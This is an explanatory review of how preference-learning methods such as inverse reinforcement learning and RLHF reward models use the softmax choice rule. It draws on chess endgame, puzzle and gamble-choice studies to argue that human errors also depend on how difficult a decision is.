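# Human errors that depend on how difficult a choice is, and what they do to preference learning

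## The softmax choice rule and what it says about mistakes

Preference learning is the inference of what people want from what they choose, such as the roads they drive, the moves they make in a game, or which of two answers they pick. Economists use it to predict how buyers would respond to a new tax. Builders of AI systems use it because nobody can write down everything a person wants from a robot or a chatbot. Any such method has to account for mistakes, because people sometimes choose an option that is worse by their own values, and a program that treated every choice as a true preference would learn the mistakes too. Most methods use the softmax choice rule, under which the probability of a mistake depends on how much worse the chosen option is by the person's own values. This conflicts with the common observation that people also make more mistakes when the better option is hard to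 find, even if the difference in value is the same.

### Inferring wants from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning is the usual method for inferring a reward from a sequence of actions. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward, such as 1 for a win at chess, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and searches for the behaviour that collects the most of it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces the method to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, and shows that econometricians had been working on nearly the same problem under another name. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of is Google Maps, where engineers used 110 million trips to fit a 360-million-parameter function for how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved a measure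 of route quality by 16 to 24%.

A person in some state, such as a driver at a junction, picks one of several actions. Each action has a value, which is the immediate reward plus later rewards, usually discounted for delay. A perfect chooser always takes the action with the highest value. But two drivers with the same destination will turn different ways at the same junction, and a model of perfect choice gives at least one of those turns a probability of zero unless the two have equal value. To fit real data, the model has to include some noise.

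The softmax choice rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality after a distribution in statistical mechanics, puts it in like this:

P(option a) = exp(β × value of a) / sum over all options b of exp(β × value of b)

The parameter β is the precision. It sets how strongly choices respond to value, and Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe its range: at zero the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit the person always chooses the best option. With only two options the rule reduces to

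P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap))

where the gap, or value gap, is the difference in value, to the person choosing, between the better option and the other. Take β = 1 and a gap of 2. Then exp(−2) is about 0.135, the better option has a probability of 0.88, and the person errs 12% of the time. A gap of 1 raises the error rate to 27%, and a gap of 4 cuts it to just under 2%.

The formula depends only on the product of β and the gap. A person with β = 2 and a gap of 1 also errs 12% of the time, so the scale of the values has no meaning until β is fixed. Adding the same amount to every option's value doesn't change the probabilities either, because the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal β times the difference in their values. Choice frequencies therefore reveal at most differences in value, as Rawat and Rust point out.

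The same formula is used in training chatbots, where a human judge reads two responses to one prompt and picks the better. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces it as the Bradley-Terry model. Each item has a positive strength p, and the judge prefers item i to item j with probability p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). If each strength is written as the exponential of a reward, this becomes the two-option softmax with a precision of 1. Developers then train a reward model, a neural network that scores each response, to make the judges' actual picks as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences, with two equal rewards giving a probability of one half. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the model's assumptions that the probability depends only on this difference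 and that preferences never run in a circle, and adds that the listed assumptions are often violated in practice.

### Equal gaps, equal error rates

Suppose a person values each pound at one unit, has β = 1, and can take either £12 or £10 in cash. The gap in value is 2, so the softmax rule gives an error rate of 12%. Now suppose the same amounts are in two sealed envelopes, marked "7 × 8 − 44 pounds" and "91 ÷ 7 − 3 pounds", and the person has three seconds to choose. The gap is still 2, so the rule gives the same error rate. But hardly anyone would leave the larger pile of cash, while a fair number of people would take the wrong envelope. Raising β enough to fit the cash choice would make the rule predict almost no errors with the envelopes too.

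A fixed-precision softmax uses the same β for every decision a person faces. Under this rule, two decisions with the same option values have the same error rate, even if one is harder than the other.

The condition concerns the whole set of option values, including how many options there are. Softmax predicts more errors when there are more bad options, because each one takes some of the probability. The table gives the chance of not choosing the best option when β = 1 and all the other options are worse by the same gap.

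| Value gap | 1 worse option | 3 worse options | 9 worse options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 65% | 85% |
| 1 | 27% | 52% | 77% |
| 2 | 12% | 29% | 55% |
| 4 | 2% | 5% | 14% |

So evidence that people play worse in positions with many legal moves does not refute the rule. Softmax also makes at least one mistake more likely over a longer sequence, because each step is another chance to go wrong. On a route with ten junctions, each with one wrong turn and a gap of 2, the chance of at least one wrong turn is 72%. A fair test of difficulty has to hold the number of options and steps constant, or calculate the errors softmax already predicts from them and look at what remains.

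### A walker in a maze

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, illustrate the problem with a thought experiment. A walker in a maze will go to a blue star, but prefers an orange star when both are available. When the walls change so that the orange star is harder to find, the walker heads for the blue star, even though the best route to the orange one is no longer than before.

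The walker's preferences are the same in both mazes, and so is what it takes to satisfy them. Under the softmax rule, the two stars therefore have the same values in both mazes, and the walker should favour orange equally often in each. Any star values that make orange the likelier goal in the easy maze also make it the likelier goal in the hard one. Giving the hard maze its own, lower precision β moves the choice towards an even split but never past it, so this can't explain a walker who goes to the blue star most of the time in that maze. Jacob and colleagues respond with a model that gives the walker an inference budget, which is the amount of search done before each move.

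Softmax can be partly defended by changing how the values that go into the rule are computed. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) distinguishes two methods. The simpler one assumes that the person will act perfectly from the next step on. The other assumes that the person will keep making softmax errors, and lowers the values in advance to account for them. Under the second method, a route with serious wrong turns is worth less from the start, so softmax could well predict that a walker in a maze with many of them will go to the blue star. But the reduction in value still depends on the number of wrong turns and how much each one sets the walker back. Arrows painted on the floor at every junction would change neither, so the predicted behaviour would stay the same, while a real walker would follow the arrows straight to the orange star.

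The maze is an invented example, and it shows only what a softmax model cannot represent. Finding out whether people behave like the walker requires experiments and game records.

### What counts as difficulty

Difficulty is anything that makes the best option harder to identify without changing the value gap between the options. It has several sources, which often occur together.

Some decisions are hard to compute. A chess player sees the whole board and knows the rules, but still has to work out what each move is worth. Tan and colleagues cite research finding that many decision problems people face are computationally intractable to solve optimally, so people rely on heuristics. One heuristic is to consider only a few familiar options. In an example from Cundy and Filan, someone crossing a city weighs a taxi against walking and never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle, which might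 have been the fastest way. If this person takes the taxi, a program that infers preferences should not conclude that they like riding in taxis.

Other decisions are hard because the options are difficult to compare. If one flat is cheaper and another is nearer to work, the rent and travel times are easy to read but hard to weigh against each other. Perception can also make a choice hard. Jacob and colleagues use records of a game in which a speaker sees three colour patches and describes one so that a partner can pick it out. The people who collected the data had already sorted its 46,994 rounds into easy, medium and hard by how alike the colours look. At every level, both players win if the partner picks the right patch, so the stakes are the same and only telling the colours apart gets harder. Memory can cause difficulty too. A diner choosing between two restaurants last visited a year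 ago may have a clear favourite but be unable to recall which it was.

Three other things produce errors and are easy to confuse with difficulty.

Closeness in value is the most important, because softmax already covers it. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which studies human comparisons of chatbot responses, reports more annotation errors where raters expressed a slight preference than where they expressed a strong one, and explains that it is fairly clear when one response is much better. This is the pattern in the first column of the table above, so by itself it is not evidence for difficulty in the sense used here. It is not clean evidence for softmax either, because a rater who cannot tell which of two long answers is better may well mark the preference as slight. The small reported margin would then reflect a hard comparison, and the true gap could be large.

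Skill varies between people, while difficulty varies between decisions. Jacob and colleagues sort the colour game data by difficulty and also by skill, grouping pairs of players by the share of games they won. In their chess data, a player's own rating measures skill, while the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game measure difficulty. A softmax model can represent differences in skill by giving each person a separate β. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) analyses a standard baseline of this kind, in which the analyst assigns each demonstrator a precision before fitting the reward, possibly based on how far from optimal that demonstrator is declared to be. But a separate β for each person still gives that person the same error rate for the cash and the envelopes. Difficulty also depends on skill, since a mating combination that is too hard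 for a beginner may be trivial for a master, so comparisons of difficulty make sense only for the same people or for groups of similar strength.

Finally, inattentive slips are errors such as clicking the wrong button. The simplest model of them resembles ε-greedy, a rule that reinforcement learning programs use to explore. The program takes the best option with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks a worse one at random. With ε at 2%, the error rate is 2% whether the gap is 1 or 100, and whether the decision is easy or hard. Under softmax with β = 1, by contrast, the error rate at a gap of 10 is only about one in 22,000. A dataset in which people regularly make errors that lose a lot of value in easy decisions probably contains slips, and an analyst who ignores them will underestimate the precision of the other choices.

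### What counts as an error

So far, an error has meant choosing an option that is worse by the chooser's own values, but choices alone do not show whether someone has made one. Rawat and Rust show that if the reward of each action is set to the logarithm of the probability with which people choose it, the reward fits any record of behaviour perfectly, whatever the people wanted. If the walker in the hard maze picks the blue star three times in four, this reward makes blue the better star, and nothing in the record contradicts it. Tan and colleagues describe a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed that even a strong bias towards simple explanations does not rule out absurd ones, such as the hypothesis that people are trying to satisfy their preferences as little as possible.

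To count errors, a researcher needs an independent way to tell which option was better. Games provide one because their rules define the player's goal. In a solved game, or a solved part of one such as a chess endgame with few pieces, exhaustive computation gives the true result of every move, so a move that turns a win into a draw is certainly a mistake. Elsewhere in chess, researchers have to rely on a strong engine instead. Sport can also provide a benchmark. Rawat and Rust mention work on professional tennis players that treats the server's reward as known, 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and infers servers' beliefs about their chances from their choice of serve. But a serve that looks like a miscalculation may be a sensible choice given a false belief.

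Experimenters can create a benchmark for errors by setting the payoffs themselves. If participants earn points that convert into money, and one option is certain to pay more points, choosing the other is an error, assuming the participant wants the money. This is less clear when the options carry risk, because a person who turns down the gamble with the higher average payoff may simply dislike risk. Errors are easiest to identify when a question has a correct answer, such as which of two grids contains more dots, because the participant's tastes don't affect which answer is correct. But these questions are unlike the choices that preference learning is meant for, where the unknown is what the person wants.

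The benchmarks all leave the effort of thinking out of the value gap. A walker who finds it tiresome to study the maze and settles for the blue star may be acting sensibly, all things considered, but the choice still counts as an error because the orange star was the better option. This is the useful way to count errors for preference learning, because it would be wrong to record a preference for blue whether the walker failed to find the route to the orange star or didn't make the effort to look for it.

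### Why the rule stays in use

Softmax is used largely because it is convenient. It has one parameter, gives every option some probability, and has a likelihood smooth enough for standard fitting methods. It also follows from a simple model of noise, in which each option's value receives an independent random shock and the person takes the option with the highest total. If the shocks follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve from the statistics of extreme values, the choice probabilities are exactly the softmax ones, with β equal to one over the scale of the shocks. Shocks from the more familiar normal distribution give no such formula and require much more computing.

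The two traditions in the survey by Rawat and Rust interpret the shocks differently. Econometricians treat them as part of what the person wants, a passing circumstance that the person knows about and the observer does not, so no choice is a mistake. The first Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning, published in 2007, treats departures from the best action as errors of optimisation. Only the second reading makes softmax a theory of mistakes. On either reading, a fixed β assumes that the shocks have the same spread in every decision, which is hard to believe in the example of the cash and the envelopes.

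Machine learning researchers most often justify the softmax rule by maximum entropy, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues brought to the field in 2008. Entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution is spread, and for choice probabilities p it equals −Σ p log p. Suppose an analyst knows only how much value a person obtains on average. Many patterns of choice would produce that average, and under the maximum entropy principle the analyst picks the one with the highest entropy, since any other would assume structure that the data don't support. Maximising entropy while requiring that the probabilities sum to one and the average value matches gives a log p for each option equal to β times its value plus a constant, where β is the multiplier on the average-value constraint. Taking exponentials gives the softmax rule. Ziebart's group matched average features of routes instead of a known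 value, which yields the same form, and their model of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths they had held back for testing.

This is a sound argument about what to assume in ignorance, and it has less to do with how people choose than its prominence suggests. An analyst who can tell easy decisions from hard ones is no longer so ignorant. Give the same procedure two averages to match, one for each kind of decision, and it returns two multipliers, which is to say a separate precision for the easy decisions and for the hard ones. Maximum entropy thus supports a single β only for somebody who has no information about difficulty or has decided to ignore it. (Economists have another derivation, from the cost of acquiring information, which bears more directly on options that are hard to perceive.)

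Designers still commonly set β by hand. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) state in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most current Bayesian methods require this. To test the effect of a wrong setting, they simulated demonstrators in small grid worlds at four levels of precision, from random to optimal, and had their program learn from each one, assuming each of the four levels in turn. With few demonstrations, the program did best when it assumed a less precise demonstrator than the true one. In general, slightly underestimating precision did less harm than overestimating it. Each demonstrator had one true β, so the test does not cover cases where no single β is right.

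Estimating β from the data does not remove that possibility. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) notes that a designer may either fix the parameter or fit it jointly with the reward, and then lets precision vary across the features of a task, depending on what the demonstrator was attending to. The plain joint fit still produces one β for all decisions. If a person is precise about the cash and imprecise about the envelopes, the fitted value falls between the two, and the model predicts too many errors in the easy choices and too few in the hard ones.

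## Decisions that are hard to compute: chess, puzzles and planning

Chess endgames are a good place to test whether people err more when a decision is harder but the stakes are the same, because computers have solved every position with six or fewer pieces. A tablebase, which stores these solutions, shows whether each legal move leads to a win, a draw or a loss if both sides play perfectly from then on. Many of these positions are still hard even for the world's best players.

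### Blunders in solved endgames

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, collected such positions from about 200 million amateur games on the Free Internet Chess Server and about a million games from international tournaments. They left out positions in which the player to move was already lost, since no move could make the result worse. This left 24.6 million amateur decisions and 880,000 tournament decisions. They counted a move as a blunder if it worsened the result the player could force, from a win to a draw or loss, or from a draw to a loss.

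They compared skill, time and difficulty as predictors of blunders. For skill they used the Elo rating, a score based on past results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect about 0.91 points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For time they used the seconds left on the clock, in amateur games that gave each player three minutes. Their main measure of difficulty was the blunder potential, b/n, where b of the n legal moves are blunders. A player who moved at random would blunder with this probability.

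Small differences in blunder potential mattered more than large differences in skill. Amateurs rated 1200 blundered less often at a given blunder potential than amateurs rated 1800 did at a potential 0.2 higher. Players rated 2700, among the strongest in the world, blundered more often at a potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3.

Anderson and colleagues measured predictive power by training a classifier on 600,000 amateur decisions, half of them blunders, so that random guessing would be right half the time.

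| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 0.50 |
| Time left | 0.53 |
| Both players' ratings | 0.55 |
| Blunder potential alone | 0.73 |
| All difficulty measures | 0.75 |
| Difficulty, ratings and time | 0.75 |

Once the classifier had the difficulty measures, adding ratings and time did not improve its predictions. When 720 chess players tried the same task, judging which of two positions had produced a blunder, they were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the classifier.

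### What softmax already predicts

These results look like strong evidence that difficulty drives errors, but most of the predictive power comes from blunder potential, and a fixed-precision softmax also predicts more errors when more of the options are bad. Anderson and colleagues fitted their data with a simple formula. Suppose a player is c times as likely to pick any given sound move as any given blunder. Then

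P(blunder) = b / (c × (n − b) + b)

This is the softmax rule, which gives each option a weight of exp(β × its value), applied to options with only two values. Dividing every weight by that of a blunder leaves 1 for each blunder and exp(β × gap) for each sound move, where the gap is the difference in value between the two. This gives the same formula with c = exp(β × gap). The best fits were c ≈ 15 for the amateurs, which makes β × gap about 2.7, and c ≈ 100 for the tournament players, which makes it about 4.6.

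The formula also reproduces the comparison between experts and amateurs. It predicts a blunder rate of 8.3% for experts (c = 100) at a potential of 0.9, and 2.8% for amateurs (c = 15) at a potential of 0.3. So a softmax model with one precision for each group implies that experts in dangerous positions blunder more than amateurs in safe ones, even if the dangerous positions are no harder to think about.

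Salant and Spenkuch (2022), in *Complexity and Choice*, studied a much larger set of online endgames and found two more patterns that fit softmax. Replacing a losing move with a drawing one raised the rate of mistakes by 0.84 percentage points, about 14% of the average rate. Softmax predicts an increase because a draw is closer in value to a win than a loss is. Adding moves while keeping the shares of winning, drawing and losing moves the same made practically no difference to the rate of mistakes. The formula predicts this too, since it depends only on the ratio of b to n.

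Anderson and colleagues point out that their formula does not account for some blunders being worse than others. If a win is worth 1, a draw a half and a loss 0, turning a win into a loss is twice as bad as turning it into a draw. Two positions with the same b and n can therefore have different value gaps, and a proper softmax model would predict different error rates for them.

### Looking one move deeper

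A better test is whether errors are still predictable with b and n fixed. Anderson and colleagues ran this test using measures from one move ahead. For each move the player could make, they counted the opponent's legal replies and how many of those replies would be blunders.

Suppose a player can capture a pawn, but doing so turns a win into a draw. The mistake is easy to recognise if almost any reply by the opponent secures the draw, but the player may well overlook it if only one reply in twelve does. Under perfect play the capture leads to a draw in both cases, so a fixed-precision softmax over these results gives it the same probability in each.

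With b and n fixed, a classifier using these deeper measures averaged about 0.70 accuracy, and adding all the other information raised that only to 0.71. In positions with a single sound move, blunders became more common as they became harder to punish, as expected. In positions with a single blunder, they became less common as they became harder to punish, and Anderson and colleagues leave the reason as an open question.

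The accuracy of 0.70 is better evidence for difficulty than the 0.75, but it has two weaknesses. One is that the deeper measures partly reveal the stakes, meaning whether the player was protecting a win or a draw, and some of the accuracy may come from that. By definition, a player in a lost position cannot blunder. If the player makes a sound move in a won position, the opponent therefore has no blunders available, but after a sound move in a drawn position the opponent often has some.

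The other weakness is that the opponent is human and will often miss the right reply when only one move punishes a blunder. On average, such a blunder therefore hurts the player's result less than the tablebase value implies. A softmax model that used practical chances of winning instead of perfect-play results would also predict more of these blunders. So fixing b and n removes one source of variation in the value gap but does not hold the gap constant.

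### Positions where stronger players do worse

Some endgame positions occur thousands of times in the amateur games. Everyone who reaches such a position has the same legal moves, the same possible blunders and the same results under perfect play. Anderson and colleagues took the 25 positions with more than 500 blunders each and found that a player's rating predicted blunders with an accuracy of 0.62, so skill does matter once the position is fixed.

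Among the most common positions, Anderson and colleagues found several in which the blunder rate rose with players' ratings and several in which it stayed flat, though one would expect it to fall in most positions. In their examples of rising error rates, the player to move had a forced win and could do no worse than draw. These errors can't be explained as clever gambles, because the player had nothing to gain by giving up the win.

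A softmax model in which each person has their own β can't account for this. When every blunder in a position loses half a point, a higher β always means fewer blunders. The stronger player would therefore need a higher β than the weaker one in ordinary endgames but a lower β in these. Perhaps stronger players had learned a rule of thumb that works in most endgames but fails in these. The examples show that such positions exist but not how common they are, and all the games were very fast.

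### Choosing between winning moves

An endgame position often has many winning moves. Under perfect play they are all worth the same, so softmax gives each the same probability. This holds for any β, even if an analyst picks a different β for every position, because multiplying equal values by the same number leaves them equal. If players choose some of these moves more often than others, the cause must be something that softmax over perfect-play results leaves out.

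In *Complexity and Satisficing*, a revised version of their earlier study, Salant and Spenkuch (2024) looked for such differences in rated games played on the website Lichess between 2013 and 2020. They kept positions with at least one winning move and at least one that gave up the win. To limit the sample to experienced players, they dropped each player's first thousand endgame moves from winning positions. This left about 227 million decisions by 237,000 players, with an average of 20.6 legal moves per decision, 15.5 of them winning. Players gave up the win 6% of the time, about a quarter as often as they would have by moving at random. They went on to win 74% of games after a winning move and 31% after a move that gave up the win.

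Their main measure of a move's complexity is depth, the number of moves to checkmate if the winning side mates as quickly as possible and the losing side holds out as long as it can. They also use width, the number of replies the opponent has. Both are proxies for the size of the tree of continuations a player would have to examine.

Players chose complex winning moves less often than simple ones. A winning move had a 16.7% chance of being played on average, and an increase of one standard deviation in depth, about 18 moves, lowered that chance by 13.9 percentage points. Width had a smaller effect. Salant and Spenkuch put it at 3.9 points per standard deviation, although the coefficient and standard deviation in their tables imply about 1.7. By contrast, players chose each losing move only about 0.5% of the time, but an extra standard deviation of depth raised that by about 0.2 points. In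 the 2022 version, which compared moves within the same position, the simplest winning move was about 30 points more likely to be played than the most complex one.

Salant and Spenkuch explain this with satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for taking the first option that seems good enough. In their model, a player examines moves in some order, forms a noisy estimate of each one's value, and plays the first whose estimate exceeds a threshold. Complexity adds noise to the estimates, which makes the player more likely to reject a winning move and to accept a losing one. Suppose a winning move is worth 1, a losing move is worth 0, and the threshold is 0.5. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.25, a player who examines the winning move accepts it 98% of the time, and one who examines the losing move accepts it 2% of the time. With a standard deviation of 1, the figures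 are 69% and 31%.

A maximising player instead picks the move with the highest estimated value. Suppose there are ten winning moves, and the player can value nine of them almost exactly but has a very noisy estimate of the tenth. The tenth will look best nearly half the time, because the player overestimates it about half the time. Making one winning move more complex should therefore lead a maximising player to choose the other winning moves less often, whereas a satisficing player should choose them more often.

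In the Lichess data, players chose the other winning moves more often. This was also true when Salant and Spenkuch looked only at positions with ten or fewer moves, at slow games, or at positions where every winning move was at least 50 moves from mate. They could statistically reject maximising for more than 80% of the 61,337 players with at least a thousand decisions each. The test covers a broad class of models, including ones in which players consider only some of the moves before picking the best. A model that adds noise to complex options but still assumes that people pick the highest estimate would therefore predict the wrong change in how often players choose the other winning moves.

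### Quick wins and practical chances

Salant and Spenkuch give two reasons to doubt a simpler explanation for the effect of depth, that it reflects a preference for winning quickly rather than the difficulty of the choice. First, the pattern persists when every winning move is at least 50 moves from mate, where people can hardly tell which win is faster. Second, among winning moves of equal depth, players avoid the ones with greater width, even though these lead to slightly shorter games. The games are shorter because an opponent with more replies is more likely to choose one that allows a quicker mate.

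Practical chances are a harder objection to answer. A player who expects to make mistakes later has good reason to avoid a long win, because it leaves more opportunities to spoil it. If every move loses, the same player should prefer the longest loss, because it gives the opponent more opportunities to go wrong. A softmax model that lowers values in advance for expected errors, like one that Cundy and Filan compared, would therefore predict the depth results for both winning and losing moves. The width results fit this account less well, though a winning move that leaves the opponent many replies could also be riskier to follow up. So the Lichess study holds the value gap fixed under perfect play, but not necessarily in practice.

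The 2022 version also examined how difficulty interacts with skill and time. Players with chess titles made almost as many mistakes as other players when the quickest available mate was less than about 30 moves away, but clearly fewer when it was further away. Slower games reduced mistakes most when the win was many moves away, and the extra time helped titled players more than others. We would expect this pattern if errors come from calculations that a player cannot finish.

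### Judging a move without playing it

An experiment by Salant and Spenkuch avoids the problem of practical chances, because participants did not have to play on. Each of 3,966 online chess players saw 25 endgame positions with one legal move highlighted, and had between 5 and 45 seconds to say whether the move was winning, drawing or losing. They knew the three answers were equally likely. Each correct answer earned one ticket in a raffle for twenty $100 gift certificates.

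Here the value gap is fixed, because there are always three answers, one of them right, and a mistake always means one ticket fewer. Neither a preference for quick wins nor a future blunder affects the reward. A fixed-precision softmax therefore predicts the same error rate for every move, however complex.

Error rates rose steadily with depth, by about 0.62 percentage points per move. The average error rate for winning and losing moves was 31% and depths ranged fairly evenly from 0 to 50, so the fitted line runs from about 15% to about 47%. To match both ends, a softmax model would need a precision of about 2.4 per ticket for the shallowest moves and 0.8 for the deepest. Among moves by the same piece in the same position, the effect of depth was stronger, at about 1.07 points per move, so the board's overall look cannot explain it.

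The evidence for width is weaker. Greater width raised error rates overall, but among the Lichess users its effect was not statistically significant after accounting for depth. The participants were also volunteers who answered advertisements and forum posts and played for small prizes. Still, the experiment isolates difficulty better than any of the data on moves in real games.

Tablebases do not cover positions earlier in a game. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020) studied more than 100,000 moves from professional tournaments. It compared players rated at least 2500 with a chess program restricted to roughly human strength, and graded both with a far stronger program. In complex positions the players departed from the restricted program's choices more often, but did not play systematically worse. Counting every departure as a mistake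 would therefore have shown an effect of difficulty that the grades do not support. This study did not hold the value gap fixed either.

### Knapsacks, routes and logic puzzles

Depth and width are specific to games. Researchers at the University of Melbourne have instead used measures of hardness from computer science, which apply to many kinds of problem. Much of this work uses the knapsack problem, in which a person sees items with different values and weights and has to find the most valuable set within a weight limit. Shopping on a budget and fitting tasks into a day have the same structure. No known method solves every large case quickly.

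*How Humans Solve Complex Problems* (Murawski and Bossaerts, 2016) describes an experiment in which 20 people tried eight knapsack problems, with two attempts at each and four minutes per attempt. They found the best set of items in 37% of attempts, and success rates for individual problems ranged from 3% to 74%.

The researchers measured hardness with an algorithm called Sahni-k. With k = 0, it is the greedy rule, which keeps adding the item with the most value per unit of weight that still fits. For example, with a weight limit of 10, the items might be one of weight 6 and value 9 and two of weight 5 and value 7. The greedy rule picks the heavier item, which leaves no room for another, so the total value is 9. The two lighter items together are worth 14. With k = 1, the algorithm finds this pair because it tries every item as a forced first choice before applying the greedy rule. A problem's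 hardness is the smallest k that solves it, and people's success rates fell as this k rose.

But this does not show that difficulty matters apart from value. Participants earned more the closer they came to the best possible total, and on average they reached 97.4% of it. They came closer to the best total on problems with lower success rates, with a correlation of 0.84 across the eight problems. So people missed the best set most often when missing it reduced their earnings least, which softmax would also predict.

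Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, used yes/no questions, so each answer was either right or wrong. One group had up to 40 seconds per question to decide whether a route through 20 cities could be kept within a given length. Another had up to 110 seconds to decide whether any setting of five on/off variables would satisfy every condition in a logic puzzle. The researchers compared these results with earlier ones from a knapsack task, in which people had 25 seconds to judge whether any selection from six items could reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit. Average accuracy was between 83% and 87% in all three tasks.

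The measure of hardness here is how tightly a problem is constrained. A logic puzzle with few conditions almost always has a solution, and one with very many almost never does. Computer algorithms take longest in the narrow region between, where a random puzzle is about equally likely to have a solution or not. Researchers can therefore classify a problem as easy or hard before any person tries it, so they don't risk defining hard problems as the ones people get wrong.

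People were less accurate in that region in all three tasks, even though they spent longer on the questions there. According to the fitted models, the odds of a correct answer were lower by a factor of about eight for routes, five for logic puzzles and four for knapsacks. For example, if people got 95% of the easy route questions right, they would get about 70% of the hard ones right. The amount of reading does not explain this, because the number of conditions in the logic task had no significant effect on accuracy.

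Each question has two answers, one of them right. If every correct answer earns the same reward, the difference in value between the two answers is the same for every question, and a softmax with fixed precision predicts equal accuracy on all of them. If rewards are equal in this way, the results extend the chess finding to people with no special training and to problems that look quite different from one another.

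### How far ahead people look

People can't fully work out any of these tasks, so it matters how they simplify them. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (2012), Quentin Huys and colleagues had participants plan sequences of moves through a small network of states, gaining or losing a set amount at each step. The best sequence sometimes began with a large loss that led to a larger gain. People tended to stop evaluating a sequence as soon as they met a large loss, even when this greatly reduced their total payoff, and dislike of losses alone did not explain this. The researchers set all the payoffs, so the value gaps are known, but they varied the size of the large loss between groups and did not hold the gaps fixed.

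This kind of error differs from added noise. A person who stops planning at the first large loss will keep missing the same good plan, whereas softmax predicts that they will choose the best plan more often than any worse one. More practice or higher rewards might raise β without making that person look past the loss.

Bas van Opheusden and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise Increases Planning Depth in Human Gameplay*, studied a version of four-in-a-row that is simpler than chess but still requires a lot of calculation. They fitted a model of limited search to people's moves and found that stronger players planned further ahead, both in the laboratory and in a large set of games from a mobile app. The value gap between moves varied from position to position, and the estimated planning depth depends on the model, so the study is better evidence about what skill consists of than about how difficulty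 affects errors when the stakes are equal.

The same person also plans to different depths on different problems. In *Adaptive Planning Depth in Human Problem-Solving* (2025), Mattia Eluchans and colleagues gave people puzzles that required planning through one to eight subgoals. People tended to begin with a plan just deep enough for the puzzle. Puzzles that need deeper plans also give people more chances to go wrong, so this design does not separate difficulty from the number of steps. The finding is still a problem for algorithms that infer planning depth together with reward, if they assume that each person plans to the same depth for every decision.

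## Options that are hard to compare: choices between gambles

Chess and knapsack problems are hard because there are too many possibilities to search. A choice between two gambles can be hard even though it needs no search. Suppose gamble A is an 80% chance of $20 and gamble C is a 21% chance of $70, and each otherwise pays nothing. A person has to multiply each payout by its probability to find that A pays $16 on average and C pays $14.70. Someone who skips the multiplication has to weigh A's much better chance of paying against C's much larger prize.

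Gamble B offers a 70% chance of $21. Like C, it pays $14.70 on average, so A's average is again $1.30 higher. But choosing between A and B looks easier than choosing between A and C, because one extra dollar plainly doesn't make up for a ten-point drop in the chance of winning.

A person may care about more than a gamble's average payout, which economists call its expected value. Somebody who enjoys long shots may prefer C to A, so a researcher who sees a person choose C can't tell whether the choice was a mistake.

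### Asking for the higher average

Enke and Shubatt (2023), in *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity*, avoided this by asking a question with a correct answer. They gave 1,148 people recruited online 50 problems each from a set of 2,220, about 95% of which had just two options. Participants had to say which gamble would pay more on average if a computer ran it many times. Half became eligible for a $10 bonus, which they received if they had answered one randomly chosen problem correctly. Nobody received the gambles' payouts, so a dislike of risk or losses was no reason to pick the wrong one. When one option was a safe payment, participants picked the gamble 52% of the time, which suggests that they did not treat the task as an ordinary choice and play safe.

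In Enke and Shubatt's data, the average error rate was 27%, and the middle half of the problems had rates between 14% and 38%. With about 26 answers per problem, chance alone would make that middle range about 12 points wide, half the observed 24. Participants put their own chance of being wrong at only 18% on average. They had some sense of which problems were hard, as the correlation between stated and actual error rates across problems was 0.49.

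A correct answer earned the same bonus in every problem, so a fixed-precision softmax over the bonus would predict the same error rate for every pair, as in Salant and Spenkuch's experiment on judging chess moves. This holds even when the averages are close, because a participant who picks an option averaging $14 over one averaging $15 loses the same bonus as one who picks $4 over $15. In this task, closeness is just another source of difficulty in finding the correct answer.

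### Excess dissimilarity

Enke and Shubatt next looked for features of the problems that predict errors. They started with 46 candidates, used a regression method that discards weak predictors, and then built a simpler index by hand from a few easily interpreted features. The index is a predicted error rate, so a value of 0.3 means about 30% of people are expected to get the average-payout question wrong.

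The strongest predictor was excess dissimilarity, which measures the extent to which each gamble has advantages that the other lacks. The calculation compares what the gambles pay when both are given the same random number from 1 to 100, where higher numbers are luckier. For example, gamble A might pay $20 on any number above 20, and gamble B might pay $21 on any number above 30.

- On numbers 1 to 20, neither pays.
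- On numbers 21 to 30, A is $20 ahead. This happens 10% of the time, so it is worth $2.00 on average.
- On numbers 31 to 100, B is $1 ahead. This happens 70% of the time, so it is worth $0.70.

The total dissimilarity, which is the area between the graphs of the two cumulative distributions, is $2.70. Subtracting the $1.30 difference in average payout leaves an excess dissimilarity of $1.40.

Gamble C pays $70 on numbers 80 to 100. A pays $20 more than C on 59 numbers, which is worth $11.80, and C pays $50 more than A on 21 others, which is worth $10.50. Subtracting the same $1.30 difference in averages from the $22.30 total leaves $21. In these two pairs and in any other, excess dissimilarity is twice the total advantage of the gamble with the lower average, because the subtraction removes the part of the better gamble's advantage that nothing offsets. If one gamble is at least as good on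 every number, the measure is zero because there is no tradeoff.

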